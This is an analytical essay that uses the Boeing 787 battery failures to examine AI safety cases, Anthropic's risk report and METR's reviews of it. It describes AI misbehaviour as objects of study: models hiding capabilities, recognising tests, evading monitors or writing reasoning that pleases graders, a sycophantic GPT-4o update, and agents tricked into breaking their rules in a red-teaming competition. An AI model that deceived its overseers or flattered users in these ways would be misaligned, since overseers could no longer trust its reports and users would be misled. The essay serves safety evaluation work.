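Some AI developers now prepare safety cases, structured arguments that should make assumptions easier to notice. The developers break the main claim into smaller ones, then give evidence for each and explain why the evidence supports that claim. Assumptions should appear in this explanation, but developers sometimes leave it out.

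*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a published template in which test evidence directly supports the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. The template omits a step between the evidence and the claim. That step would have to assume at least that the test tasks resemble real attacks and that the testers got the best performance the model can give. Once these assumptions are in writing, a reviewer can ask for evidence for them.

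Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in critical systems, use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would undermine a claim. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the people writing a safety case record each defeater beside the claim it threatens. They must refute it, change the claim or the system, or accept the remaining risk and explain why. For the 787, one defeater would have been that runaway might spread when the battery is at its maximum operating temperature. The companies could not have refuted it with the 2006 test, which they ran at a much lower temperature.

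Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are worth the effort. According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing them harms developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Safety engineers similarly worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects that AI companies' claims about losing control of a model are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators form and test their own hypotheses about the risk, as scientists do.

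Feakins and colleagues accept much of this criticism but blame the way AI developers use safety cases. In other industries, engineers start a safety case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly write safety cases about the moment of release, and in effect argue that a model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

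A tester who sees only the finished model can miss assumptions made during training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Anyone who later monitors the model by reading its reasoning is assuming that this did not happen.

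### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

Anthropic published a detailed argument of this kind in August 2026. It runs to 186 pages and covers February to July, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). One part deals with misalignment, where a model's aims or behaviour conflict with what its developer intended.

In that part, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. Boeing never had to defend such a claim explicitly. Anthropic also lists limitations, which serve much the same purpose as defeaters. The table pairs four of the claims with the limitation most relevant to each. The last column gives a reason to worry more about that limitation as models improve.

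| Anthropic's claim | Limitation it acknowledges | Effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | These capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes | The model may be better at hiding what it can do |
| Experience with earlier models suggests that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely | Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale | Earlier models become a poorer guide |
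| The alignment assessment also suggests that such misalignment is unlikely | Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | The model may be better at telling a test from real use |
| Expected harm from unknown misalignment in particular contexts is low | Some forms may be more harmful and harder to find than expected | People may use the model in more contexts, with more at stake |

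Anthropic claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate a catastrophe if the misalignment were both unknown and pervasive. The safety argument relies heavily in that case on the models being well aligned or not very capable.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was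 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR thus accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it. A reader who saw only that METR agreed the risk was low would not know which part of the argument to recheck when Anthropic trained its next model.

### When the next model is more capable

Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if the model is misaligned, it is capable of causing the harm, and the safeguards fail. In this invented example, a reviewer who cannot rule out misalignment puts its probability at 1 in 10 and the probability that the safeguards fail at 1 in 2. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is capable enough, the combined probability is 1 in 2,000. If that chance rises to 1 in 2 for the next model and nothing else changes, the combined probability becomes 1 in 40. A safety argument can therefore become much weaker even if nobody has made a mistake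 in it.

Other things would probably change too. A model that is better at causing harm may also be better at recognising tests and avoiding monitors, so the three parts of the argument could weaken together, like the four control units under the galley sink.

METR's agreement with Anthropic already depended partly on the models' limited capabilities in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. Extending an assessment this way saves work, but the scope must exclude any model capable enough to invalidate the argument.

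It has become harder to tell when a model reaches that point. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Based partly on information from Anthropic, METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research had saturated by August, meaning the models scored too well for the tests to measure further progress.

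METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this danger. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

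A developer whose safety argument relies on a model's limited capabilities should therefore write down when the argument would stop holding. The safety case might state that the argument holds only while the model cannot complete a certain kind of task unaided, and name the test that checks this. If the model passes the test, or the test is no longer conclusive, the developer has to show that its alignment work and safeguards are sufficient without relying on those limits. The safety case should also record the version of any threshold it uses, since Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons in the same report.

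It is less clear what a developer must do if it cannot make the stronger argument. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop in that case. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But recording an expiry condition does little good if the developer can release the next model anyway.

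### Who reviews the argument, and what they can see

Jurkovic and colleagues at METR had limited access when they reviewed the misalignment argument. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review.

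Access has since improved. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to a Japanese news report, Akinai (2026), *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access*. The METR staff also received company hardware and workspace, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

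An outside assessor may see evidence that it cannot publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. That is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence was withheld, but they cannot check METR's judgement of it.

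Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation, wants outside reviewers to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views, competitors can copy safety methods that work, and everyone can see whether an evaluator was too friendly to the company. McCormick and colleagues note that aviation accident reports routinely include detailed flight data, and that manufacturers tolerate this because they all benefit from knowing what went wrong. But investigators usually publish those reports after an accident, while an AI reviewer may be asking a company to disclose its most valuable research before anything has happened.

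Another objection concerns independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff. Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants METR, but a bank cannot dismiss the supervisors that regulators place in it, so Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to those supervisors fails on this point.

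METR's published findings are the best reply to the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's claim about the model's abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) also issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines it described. These findings do not resolve the point about authority, because METR can tell the public that an argument is weak but cannot stop a release.

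Outside reviewers can bring different assumptions to a safety argument and, as Cotra points out, have less to gain than the company's employees from moving quickly. Developers may also object that outsiders know too little about a model to judge it. Developers do know their own systems best, and a reviewer can misread unfamiliar data. But GS Yuasa and its customers knew the 787 battery best too, and they dismissed propagation. Inside knowledge has not settled the questions about AI either. In the October assessment, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it.

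Congress could give reviewers the authority that METR lacks. Hashim and colleagues surveyed three federal proposals in December, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act includes an approval requirement, the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, and the SAFE AI Act would provide the closest access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

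Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Mowshowitz considers stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects and weaker in others. Calvin objects that the bill would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model.

The FAA had the legal authority to refuse to certify the 787 until Boeing justified the no-propagation assumption, but FAA engineers did not know that Boeing had made it. A law that gives evaluators access and the power to block a model could also require developers to submit a list of their critical assumptions, with the evidence for each and the harm expected if it is wrong.

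## Designing tests that could reveal the failure

Boeing based its assumption that thermal runaway would stay within one cell on a November 2006 test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail into a battery. It was a reasonable first experiment, but Boeing used the result to argue that certification did not require testing internal short circuits. After the incidents, investigators ran five similar tests under various conditions, and runaway spread to other cells in three of them.

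### The nail test of November 2006

GS Yuasa created a short circuit inside one cell of a fully charged battery by driving a steel nail through the cell's case and into its electrodes. The company wanted to see how the neighbouring cells behaved, whether the battery released smoke or caught fire, and how badly the case was damaged. The punctured cell heated up and vented smoke. The cells next to it became warmer but did not vent.

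The battery differed from those that later flew. It was a preproduction unit with a different arrangement of vent discs, and in 2009 the companies added seals to the case after electrolyte leaked during two other venting tests. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, GS Yuasa also had not attached the power cable, signal cable or ground wire that the battery would have had on an aircraft. The ground wire connects the battery's case to the airframe.

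The temperature was mild compared with the battery's limit of 158°F (70°C). The NTSB describes it as typical of the electronics bay in flight, 50°F to 59°F (10°C to 15°C), though the Japanese investigators say it was uncontrolled.

The NTSB could review only one nail test on a whole battery. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa said they had carried out others, but the investigators had no records of them.

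The FAA had not required the nail test. Boeing used such development tests to decide which certification tests and analyses it needed. Boeing presented the result to the FAA while settling the battery's technical requirements. It cited the result and the record of a similar industrial cell when it proposed leaving the internal short circuit test out of the certification programme, and the FAA agreed. An exploratory test that misses a problem does little harm if a stricter test follows, but here the clean result was a reason for not running the stricter test.

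### What happened when investigators repeated the test

The Japan Transport Safety Board ran three nail tests in November 2013, and Underwriters Laboratories, a testing company, ran two for the NTSB.

| Test | Case grounded? | Starting temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 10–15°C | Only the punctured cell vented |
| Japan, first trial | Yes | 70°C | Four cells vented |
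| Japan, second trial | Yes | 30°C | All eight cells vented |
| Japan, third trial | No | 30°C | Only the punctured cell vented |
| NTSB, cool battery | Yes | 11–14°C | Only the punctured cell vented |
| NTSB, hot battery | No | 70°C | All eight cells vented |

The second and third Japanese trials show that the ground wire can change the outcome of the test. With the wire attached, the punctured cell swelled and touched a metal brace inside the grounded case. Currents of up to 1,630 amperes ran through the wire, the inside of the cell reached about 950°C, and all the cells vented within 46 minutes. Without the wire, the investigators found no trace of electrical arcing, and the other seven cells did not vent.

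The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that the missing ground wire very likely explained the clean result in 2006. The NTSB's tests suggest it was only part of the explanation. When the NTSB grounded a cool battery, the punctured cell arced against the case, but runaway did not spread. When it heated an ungrounded battery to the maximum operating temperature, runaway spread to every cell. Adding a ground wire alone might not have changed GS Yuasa's 2006 result.

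The NTSB's cool test was not fully realistic either. The ground wire melted through within 30 seconds of the venting, which stopped the current along that path. On an aircraft, the signal wires' shielding and the case's mounting rails also connect the case to the airframe, but the test set-up lacked these connections.

The hot Japanese trial is weaker evidence than it appears in the table because flames may have helped the runaway spread. A spark between the nail and the test frame ignited the escaping gas about 15 seconds after the puncture, and the next cell vented only after about five minutes. Flames are less of a problem in the grounded trial at 30°C, where they appeared only when the second cell vented.

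A nail is also only a substitute for a real internal short circuit. The NTSB compared three ways of causing one: a nail, a heating pad, and a tool that dents the cell without piercing its case. *Testing the Limits* (Werfelman, 2014) reports that peak temperatures at the same place on the cell case ranged from about 240°C to 375°C depending on the method. Testers can therefore make a test easier or harder to pass by choosing a different method.

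### How much one clean trial can prove

Suppose runaway spreads with probability *p* each time testers short-circuit one cell under fixed conditions. If the trials are independent, the chance that it spreads in none of *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When no trial shows spread, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance equals 5%, and any smaller value remains compatible with the results at that confidence level.

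After one clean trial, meaning one in which runaway does not spread, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of spread is 95%, because if runaway spread in 19 cases out of 20, one test in 20 would still come out clean. Bringing the limit below 10% takes 29 clean trials with no failures. If runaway spread 10% of the time, the chance of 28 clean trials in a row would be 0.9<sup>28</sup>, or 5.2%, which is just above the 5% cutoff, and the chance of 29 would be 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or 4.7%.

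| Clean trials in a row | Highest spread probability still compatible with them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

This arithmetic counts only whether a test passed or failed and leaves out what the engineers measured. If the neighbouring cells had stayed far below the temperature at which they go into runaway, one trial would be much better evidence than the table implies. But a battery at 70°C starts 55 to 60 degrees closer to that temperature than one at 10°C to 15°C, so a safety margin measured in a cool battery may disappear in a hot one.

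Twenty-nine trials without a failure on cool, ungrounded batteries would have put an upper limit on the risk only for batteries in that state, and repeating those trials would not have changed this. A manufacturer that can destroy only a few batteries should therefore test each one under the most severe conditions it could meet in service. Even one such trial could disprove the assumption that thermal runaway cannot spread from cell to cell, though one trial without spreading would barely support it.

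The investigators tested each combination of grounding and temperature only once, so their results show that runaway can spread but give only a rough idea of how often it does, or how much grounding and heat each contribute.

### Why the qualification tests could not help

GS Yuasa ran its main electrical abuse tests at 70°C, a more demanding temperature than the nail test's. It short-circuited the battery's terminals through a low resistance and then through a high one, held a battery at 36 volts for 25 hours to overcharge it, and discharged one to zero volts. It also stored a battery at 85°C for 18 hours.

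Because no cell went into thermal runaway, the results could not show whether runaway would spread. The tests never combined the failing cell of the nail test with the hot battery of the abuse tests. GS Yuasa also did not electrically ground the battery case in any of them.

In another test, GS Yuasa had overcharged a single cell until it vented, and a flame like a blowtorch's melted through the battery box and a metal shield beside it. The engineers could then have checked whether a cell that failed for some other reason would do similar damage.

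The low-resistance short circuit also surprised the engineers, who expected the contactor, a switch inside the battery, to open and cut off the current. It stayed closed, and the current stopped only because metal strips inside the cells melted. The battery did not leak, smoke or burn, so anyone who looked only at the outcome would have considered the test a success and missed that one of the battery's protections had not worked as expected.

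### Two warnings during development

The fire at Securaplane broke out on 6 November 2006, the same month as the nail test. Staff were charging a development battery that had been in use for about 14 months, and its monitoring unit was not connected directly to the charger. Investigators could not establish the cause, but they suspected that one cell had short-circuited internally and that at least one other had then overcharged.

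GS Yuasa and Thales added a contactor and a circuit that interrupted charging when something went wrong. These addressed overcharging, the second step in the suspected sequence, but did not prevent an internal short circuit or limit its effects on neighbouring cells.

In July 2009, an auxiliary power unit battery at a UTC Aerospace Systems facility lost voltage and vented electrolyte. The companies blamed an internal short circuit caused by improper charging, so they changed the monitoring circuits to stop anyone recharging an over-discharged battery. They also added a diode module so that only the dedicated charger could charge the main battery.

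Both fixes were sensible, but each assumed that the companies had identified the right trigger. By mid-2009, they had suspected an internal short circuit in two development batteries. They could have concluded more broadly that such short circuits happen for reasons engineers do not fully understand, and tested what happens after one occurs.

Boeing later cited the 2009 event as evidence that runaway does not spread. The NTSB rejected this because nobody had designed the test to examine the factors that affect spreading. Even if the event had counted as a second clean trial under the same conditions as the nail test, it would have lowered the upper limit on the probability of spreading only from 95% to 78%.

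Counting the 2009 event while ignoring the 2006 fire would also have been inconsistent. The companies set the fire aside because they suspected overcharging, but the battery that failed in 2009 had also been charging improperly, at an excessive rate. If improper charging makes an event irrelevant to ordinary service, both events should be excluded; otherwise both should count, including the fire.

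### Were the tests "state of the art"?

At the NTSB's hearing in April 2013, a Boeing representative testified that the company had used the "state of the art in testing". The representative added that thermal runaway had not spread in the qualification tests, the nail test or the 2009 event.

The defence is fair if it means that Boeing did at least as much as aviation's written standards required. The aviation standards body RTCA (2008) published DO-311, a battery standard that Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa helped to write, after the FAA had issued its special conditions for the 787. DO-311 included a destructive overcharging test but no procedure for simulating an internal short circuit, which GS Yuasa had already done with its nail test.

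Engineers could have corrected the test's main weaknesses in 2006 without better battery science, by attaching a ground wire, warming the battery to its operating limit and repeating the trial. The Japan Transport Safety Board noted that, as a general rule, tests of aircraft systems must simulate actual operations, and it thought the 787 programme had very likely not applied this rule. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing also said the original testing was insufficient.

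In March 2013, Boeing's chief project engineer for the 787, Mike Sinnett, said that damage outside the batteries had been limited and that the aircraft had "responded exactly as we had designed and intended" (Levin, 2013, *787 shows FAA's OK no guarantee all flaws are caught*). That may be a good defence of the aircraft's ability to survive a battery failure, but not of the tests that led Boeing to expect a much milder failure.

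A Boeing spokesman argued that the lack of airline accidents over the previous decade showed that certification worked well. Levin's figures for a longer period show that certification can miss serious dangers even when the overall safety record is good. Of the 1,123 deaths on US carriers that the NTSB had investigated over 20 years, 783 occurred in five crashes in which manufacturers and regulators had not foreseen how the aircraft might fail. One of those crashes involved a rudder device that had been approved as failsafe in the 1960s.

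### A checklist and the later battery tests

The battery's history suggests five rules for testing a system whose failure modes are poorly understood. The table compares the original tests with what investigators, regulators and standards bodies later proposed.

| Rule | Original 787 tests | Later tests and guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Provoke the failure itself | Only the nail test was designed to do this | The NTSB recommended forcing one cell into runaway |
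| Test the final design as installed | GS Yuasa used an ungrounded preproduction battery | The NTSB recommended replicating the installation on the aircraft |
| Choose the worst conditions | The nail test took place at a mild temperature | The NTSB wanted conditions "that produce the most severe outcome" |
| Repeat the test | The companies documented one nail test | The NTSB's recommendation did not specify a number of trials |
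| Treat surprises as evidence | The companies fixed the suspected triggers | The FAA now lists internal cell defects as a hazard in their own right |

The NTSB also wanted the FAA to work with battery experts on how to trigger thermal runaway, since the choice of method can change the result. It welcomed the FAA's plan to help revise DO-311 but worried that a standard for batteries might still leave out how they are installed.

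RTCA's revised standard, DO-311A (December 2017), includes a test of whether a battery can contain thermal runaway. A draft of the FAA's *Guidance on Testing and Installation of Rechargeable Lithium Battery and Battery Systems* (2025) refers manufacturers of small aeroplanes to that test. The draft also warns that internal defects may not become apparent until long after a battery enters service. Short tests on new batteries can miss such defects, which is another reason to provoke the failure instead of waiting for it.

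Forcing a whole battery into thermal runaway is harder when the battery is large enough to propel an aircraft. SAE's *Verification Process for Thermal Runaway Mitigation in Large Electrical Energy Storage* (2024) offers an alternative to DO-311A's test of a complete battery with its protections disabled. Engineers first determine the worst credible runaway for the design, measured by energy released and maximum temperature, and then verify the battery's protection against it. The result depends on how well they identify that worst case.

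### Provoking failures in AI models

Checking only whether a model refuses harmful requests reveals little about what happens once somebody gets around the refusals. OpenAI tested for this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats, as a malicious user might.

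The modified copies of gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's o3 model, which the company had judged to be below its "high" capability level in both areas. This helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss. The result depends on how well the testers trained the copies, just as the severity of a battery test depends on how the failure is triggered. A more skilled attacker might produce a more capable copy.

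Testers can provoke only the failures they think of. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that none of its pre-release evaluations had specifically tracked this behaviour, although its researchers were already studying related problems.

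A list of harmful outcomes could have helped here too. One such outcome is a distressed user making a dangerous decision after talking to a chatbot. A tester who started from that outcome could have role-played such a user and would have had a good chance of noticing the flattery.

### Testing the system that people will use

In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. LMArena later said that Meta had submitted a version customised to appeal to voters and released a different one. A safety evaluation would also be misleading if it tested a different version from the one released.

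A test of the right model can still miss failures caused by changes to the software around it. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. The company blamed a change to the code that fed instructions to Grok, rather than the underlying model. It said the change was live for 16 hours and made Grok liable to echo extremist posts by users. The instructions were like the battery's ground wire, a connection outside the component that changed how it behaved, so an evaluation of the model alone could not have revealed the problem.

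A developer should test the released model with its actual instructions, tools, filters and permissions, and repeat the important tests when any of these changes. This is easier with an embedded machine-learning component, because its developers can freeze the whole configuration before approval. To test a runway detector, for example, they would run the final model on the aircraft's computer, using images from the production camera behind a real windscreen.

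### Choosing hard conditions and repeating the test

Conversation length can affect a chatbot's safety as temperature affects a battery's. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that went against its safeguards. A developer who tested the model only with single questions could miss this failure, however many they asked.

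Repeating a test costs much less for AI than for batteries, and repetition matters because a model can give different answers to the same request. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. AI agents are models that can take actions such as sending emails. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 worked, or about one in 30.

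At that rate, a single attempt would fail about 97% of the time, and 29 independent attempts would all fail about 37% of the time. A tester could easily conclude that an agent was secure when a persistent attacker would soon get through. These figures are only illustrative because the real attempts varied in skill and target, but most of the agents in the competition did break their rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

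Large numbers of trials can also be less informative than they look. Running one prompt 299 times without a failure is good evidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. It shows little about a differently worded prompt, just as 299 trials with a cool battery would show little about a hot one. Testers should vary the wording, language, length and purpose of their prompts, and report results for the worst-performing group of prompts as well as the average.

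### Treating surprises as evidence

Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company went ahead because the scored evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. It later called this the wrong decision.

The favourable user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought might have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. People often enjoy flattery, so a trial that measured whether they liked the model could produce better results because of the fault it needed to detect. OpenAI said that in future it would let qualitative concerns block a release even when the measurements looked good.

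Developers who act on a warning can still make the fix too narrow. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models that misbehaved when tested on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits. When the researchers instead trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test, its own misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero.

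A better score on the test that exposed a problem is poor evidence that the developer has solved it. While working on the fix, the developer should hold back some tests that involve different situations, though even these can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. After the Securaplane fire, the equivalent would have been to short-circuit a cell in the redesigned battery with its new charging protection switched on.

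## Judging a claim that a failure is very unlikely

In its safety assessment, Boeing estimated that a battery cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours. But two 787 batteries vented before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours. The companies had applied an accepted statistical method to data that contained no failures, so a reviewer had to look beyond the calculation to see the problem.

### How the companies arrived at 1 in 10 million

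GS Yuasa had no service record for the 787's cells, so it used the record of about 14,000 large industrial cells it had made with a similar design and process. According to the NTSB, GS Yuasa stated in its analysis that none of them had vented, leaked electrolyte or ruptured a vent disc.

If a battery has had no failures in testing or in service, that record limits how high its failure rate can plausibly be. If cells fail at a constant rate *r* per hour, the chance of no failures in *T* hours of operation is e<sup>−*rT*</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*T*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for separate trials, with the number of trials in place of *T*.

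GS Yuasa and Thales used a less cautious version. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014), its report on the Takamatsu incident, explains that they set the number of failures at zero, calculated a mean time between failures from the Poisson distribution, which describes how many random events occur in a given time, and then adjusted the result for the difference in cell size. Their 60% confidence level lowers the limit from 3/*T* to 0.92/*T*.

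The report does not give the cells' total operating time, but a rough calculation shows that such a fleet could have supported the claim. If all 14,000 cells had run for two years, or about 245 million cell-hours, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be one failure in 82 million cell-hours. That is about one in 10 million hours for an eight-cell battery. At 60% confidence, seven months of operation would have been enough. Neither calculation adjusts for cell size.

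The Japan Transport Safety Board objected to the 60% level. It thought the companies might have taken that figure from a Japanese industrial standard for electronic parts made continuously to essentially the same design. The standard also describes a calculation at 90%, and the board said the companies should have used 90% or 95%.

Raising the confidence level from 60% to 95% raises the upper limit on the estimated failure rate by a factor of 3.3. If the data supported exactly 1 in 10 million at 60% confidence, they supported only about 1 in 3 million at 95%, which is above the maximum rate allowed for a hazardous failure. The choice of confidence level could therefore have decided whether the battery complied, although it explains little of the much larger error seen in service.

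The count of zero failures also deserved scrutiny. The Japanese report says that nobody had reported a failure to GS Yuasa, so the count depended on customers noticing failures and reporting them. A single unreported failure would have more than doubled the 60% limit, from 0.92/*T* to 2.02/*T*.

### The missing comparison with aircraft use

The NTSB considered the method consistent with industry practice for components that are made by a controlled process and face similar stresses in normal use. GS Yuasa had concluded that the industrial and aircraft cells would operate under similar conditions, but the NTSB found no documented analysis comparing their environments or their duty cycles (the pattern of charging and discharging).

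The investigators' findings suggest what such a comparison should have included:

| Condition on the 787 | Why it might change the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Repeated changes of altitude | They stress the cells in a way that the industrial cells never experienced |
| Starting the auxiliary power unit | In simulated starts, currents reached about 600 amperes and a joint in one cell exceeded 100°C |
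| Cold nights on the ground | The equipment bay warms up quickly after power-up but the middle of a cell does not, so the charger may charge a cold cell |
| Small fluctuations in the charging current | They may gradually degrade the inside of a cell |

The 787's two batteries also had different duty cycles. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board, the main battery's maximum discharge current was about a sixth of the auxiliary power unit battery's. A comparison would have needed to cover both duty cycles.

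GS Yuasa defended using the industrial data by arguing that a cell's failure rate depended more on its manufacture and mechanical design than on its materials. It said the difference in chemistry might affect the consequences of a failure but not its likelihood. This is plausible for a defect such as a stray metal particle from welding, but less convincing for deposits of metallic lithium, which form during charging and depend on the temperature and the state of the electrodes.

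The NTSB said the companies should have done a structured engineering analysis of the differences, supported by tests. One option is accelerated stress testing, in which engineers expose cells to harsher conditions than they will meet in service so that failures appear sooner. This can reveal a failure mode that would never appear in thousands of cells used in a gentler environment.

More relevant data already existed, though much less of it. By September 2009, when Boeing completed the assessment, two of the 787's own development batteries had failed. Improper charging might explain both failures, but a reviewer who saw both records should still have asked why the aircraft's own battery had done worse than the industrial cells, which had no recorded failures.

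### What happened in service

At one vent in 10 million flight hours, a fleet should average 0.0052 vents in 52,000 hours. If *m* is the expected number, the chance of two or more vents is 1 − e<sup>−*m*</sup>(1 + *m*), or about 1 in 74,000. The companies' figure may have been a rate per battery. Each aircraft has two batteries, so *m* would double and the chance would be about 1 in 19,000.

This calculation treats the two vents as independent. Cold weather or a bad batch of cells could have contributed to both, which would make the second less surprising after the first. But if the claim was right, the chance of even one vent in 52,000 hours was only about 1 in 190.

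The Japan Transport Safety Board calculated an observed rate of 4 vents per 100,000 flight hours, 400 times the predicted rate. That somewhat overstates the difference, because the count of hours ended when the second vent led to the grounding, leaving out any vent-free hours that might have followed. The usual correction leaves out the last event, which halves the estimate to one vent in 52,000 hours. The lowest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence is about one vent in 146,000 hours, still nearly 70 times what the companies predicted.

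A third battery vented at Narita in January 2014, when the worldwide fleet had flown about 250,000 hours, according to a presentation by the Japan Transport Safety Board. Three events in that time give a rate 120 times the prediction. This rate is harder to interpret because Boeing had modified the batteries before the third event, and because the counting period again ends at an event.

Boeing and the FAA could have done part of this arithmetic before the first passenger flight. If the claim was right, the chance of seeing any vent would reach 5% only after about 513,000 fleet hours. They could have agreed that a vent before then would require them to reopen the safety assessment. The Boston failure came far earlier than that. The FAA announced a review of the 787's critical systems four days after the Boston failure but did not ground the aircraft until the second battery failed.

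### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculated probability is valid only if the argument behind it is sound. In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show how to include the possibility that it is not:

P(failure) = P(failure | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(failure | argument unsound) × P(argument unsound)

Suppose a reviewer accepts that the 787 battery will vent once in 10 million flight hours if the industrial cells are a fair comparison, but thinks the rate might be once in 100,000 if they are not. The reviewer's overall estimate then depends mainly on how much they trust the comparison.

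| Chance that the comparison is invalid | Overall chance of a vent per flight hour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9.1 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 5.0 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 920,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200,000 |

A reviewer with even a 1 in 100 doubt about the comparison should double the estimate. More industrial data would hardly help, because it would improve only the first half of the formula. Money spent on checking the comparison would help much more.

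The effect is greater for catastrophic failures, where the limit is 1 in a billion. If the failure rate with an unsound argument were again 1 in 100,000, the reviewer would have to be 99.99% sure the argument was sound to keep the second half of the formula alone down to 1 in a billion, and few arguments about a new technology deserve that much confidence.

A failure can be unlikely even when the argument that it is unlikely is unsound. A bridge usually stands even if its designer made an arithmetic mistake, and the 787's batteries worked on most flights. The formula therefore needs a separate estimate of the risk if the argument is unsound, and that estimate should not assume the worst.

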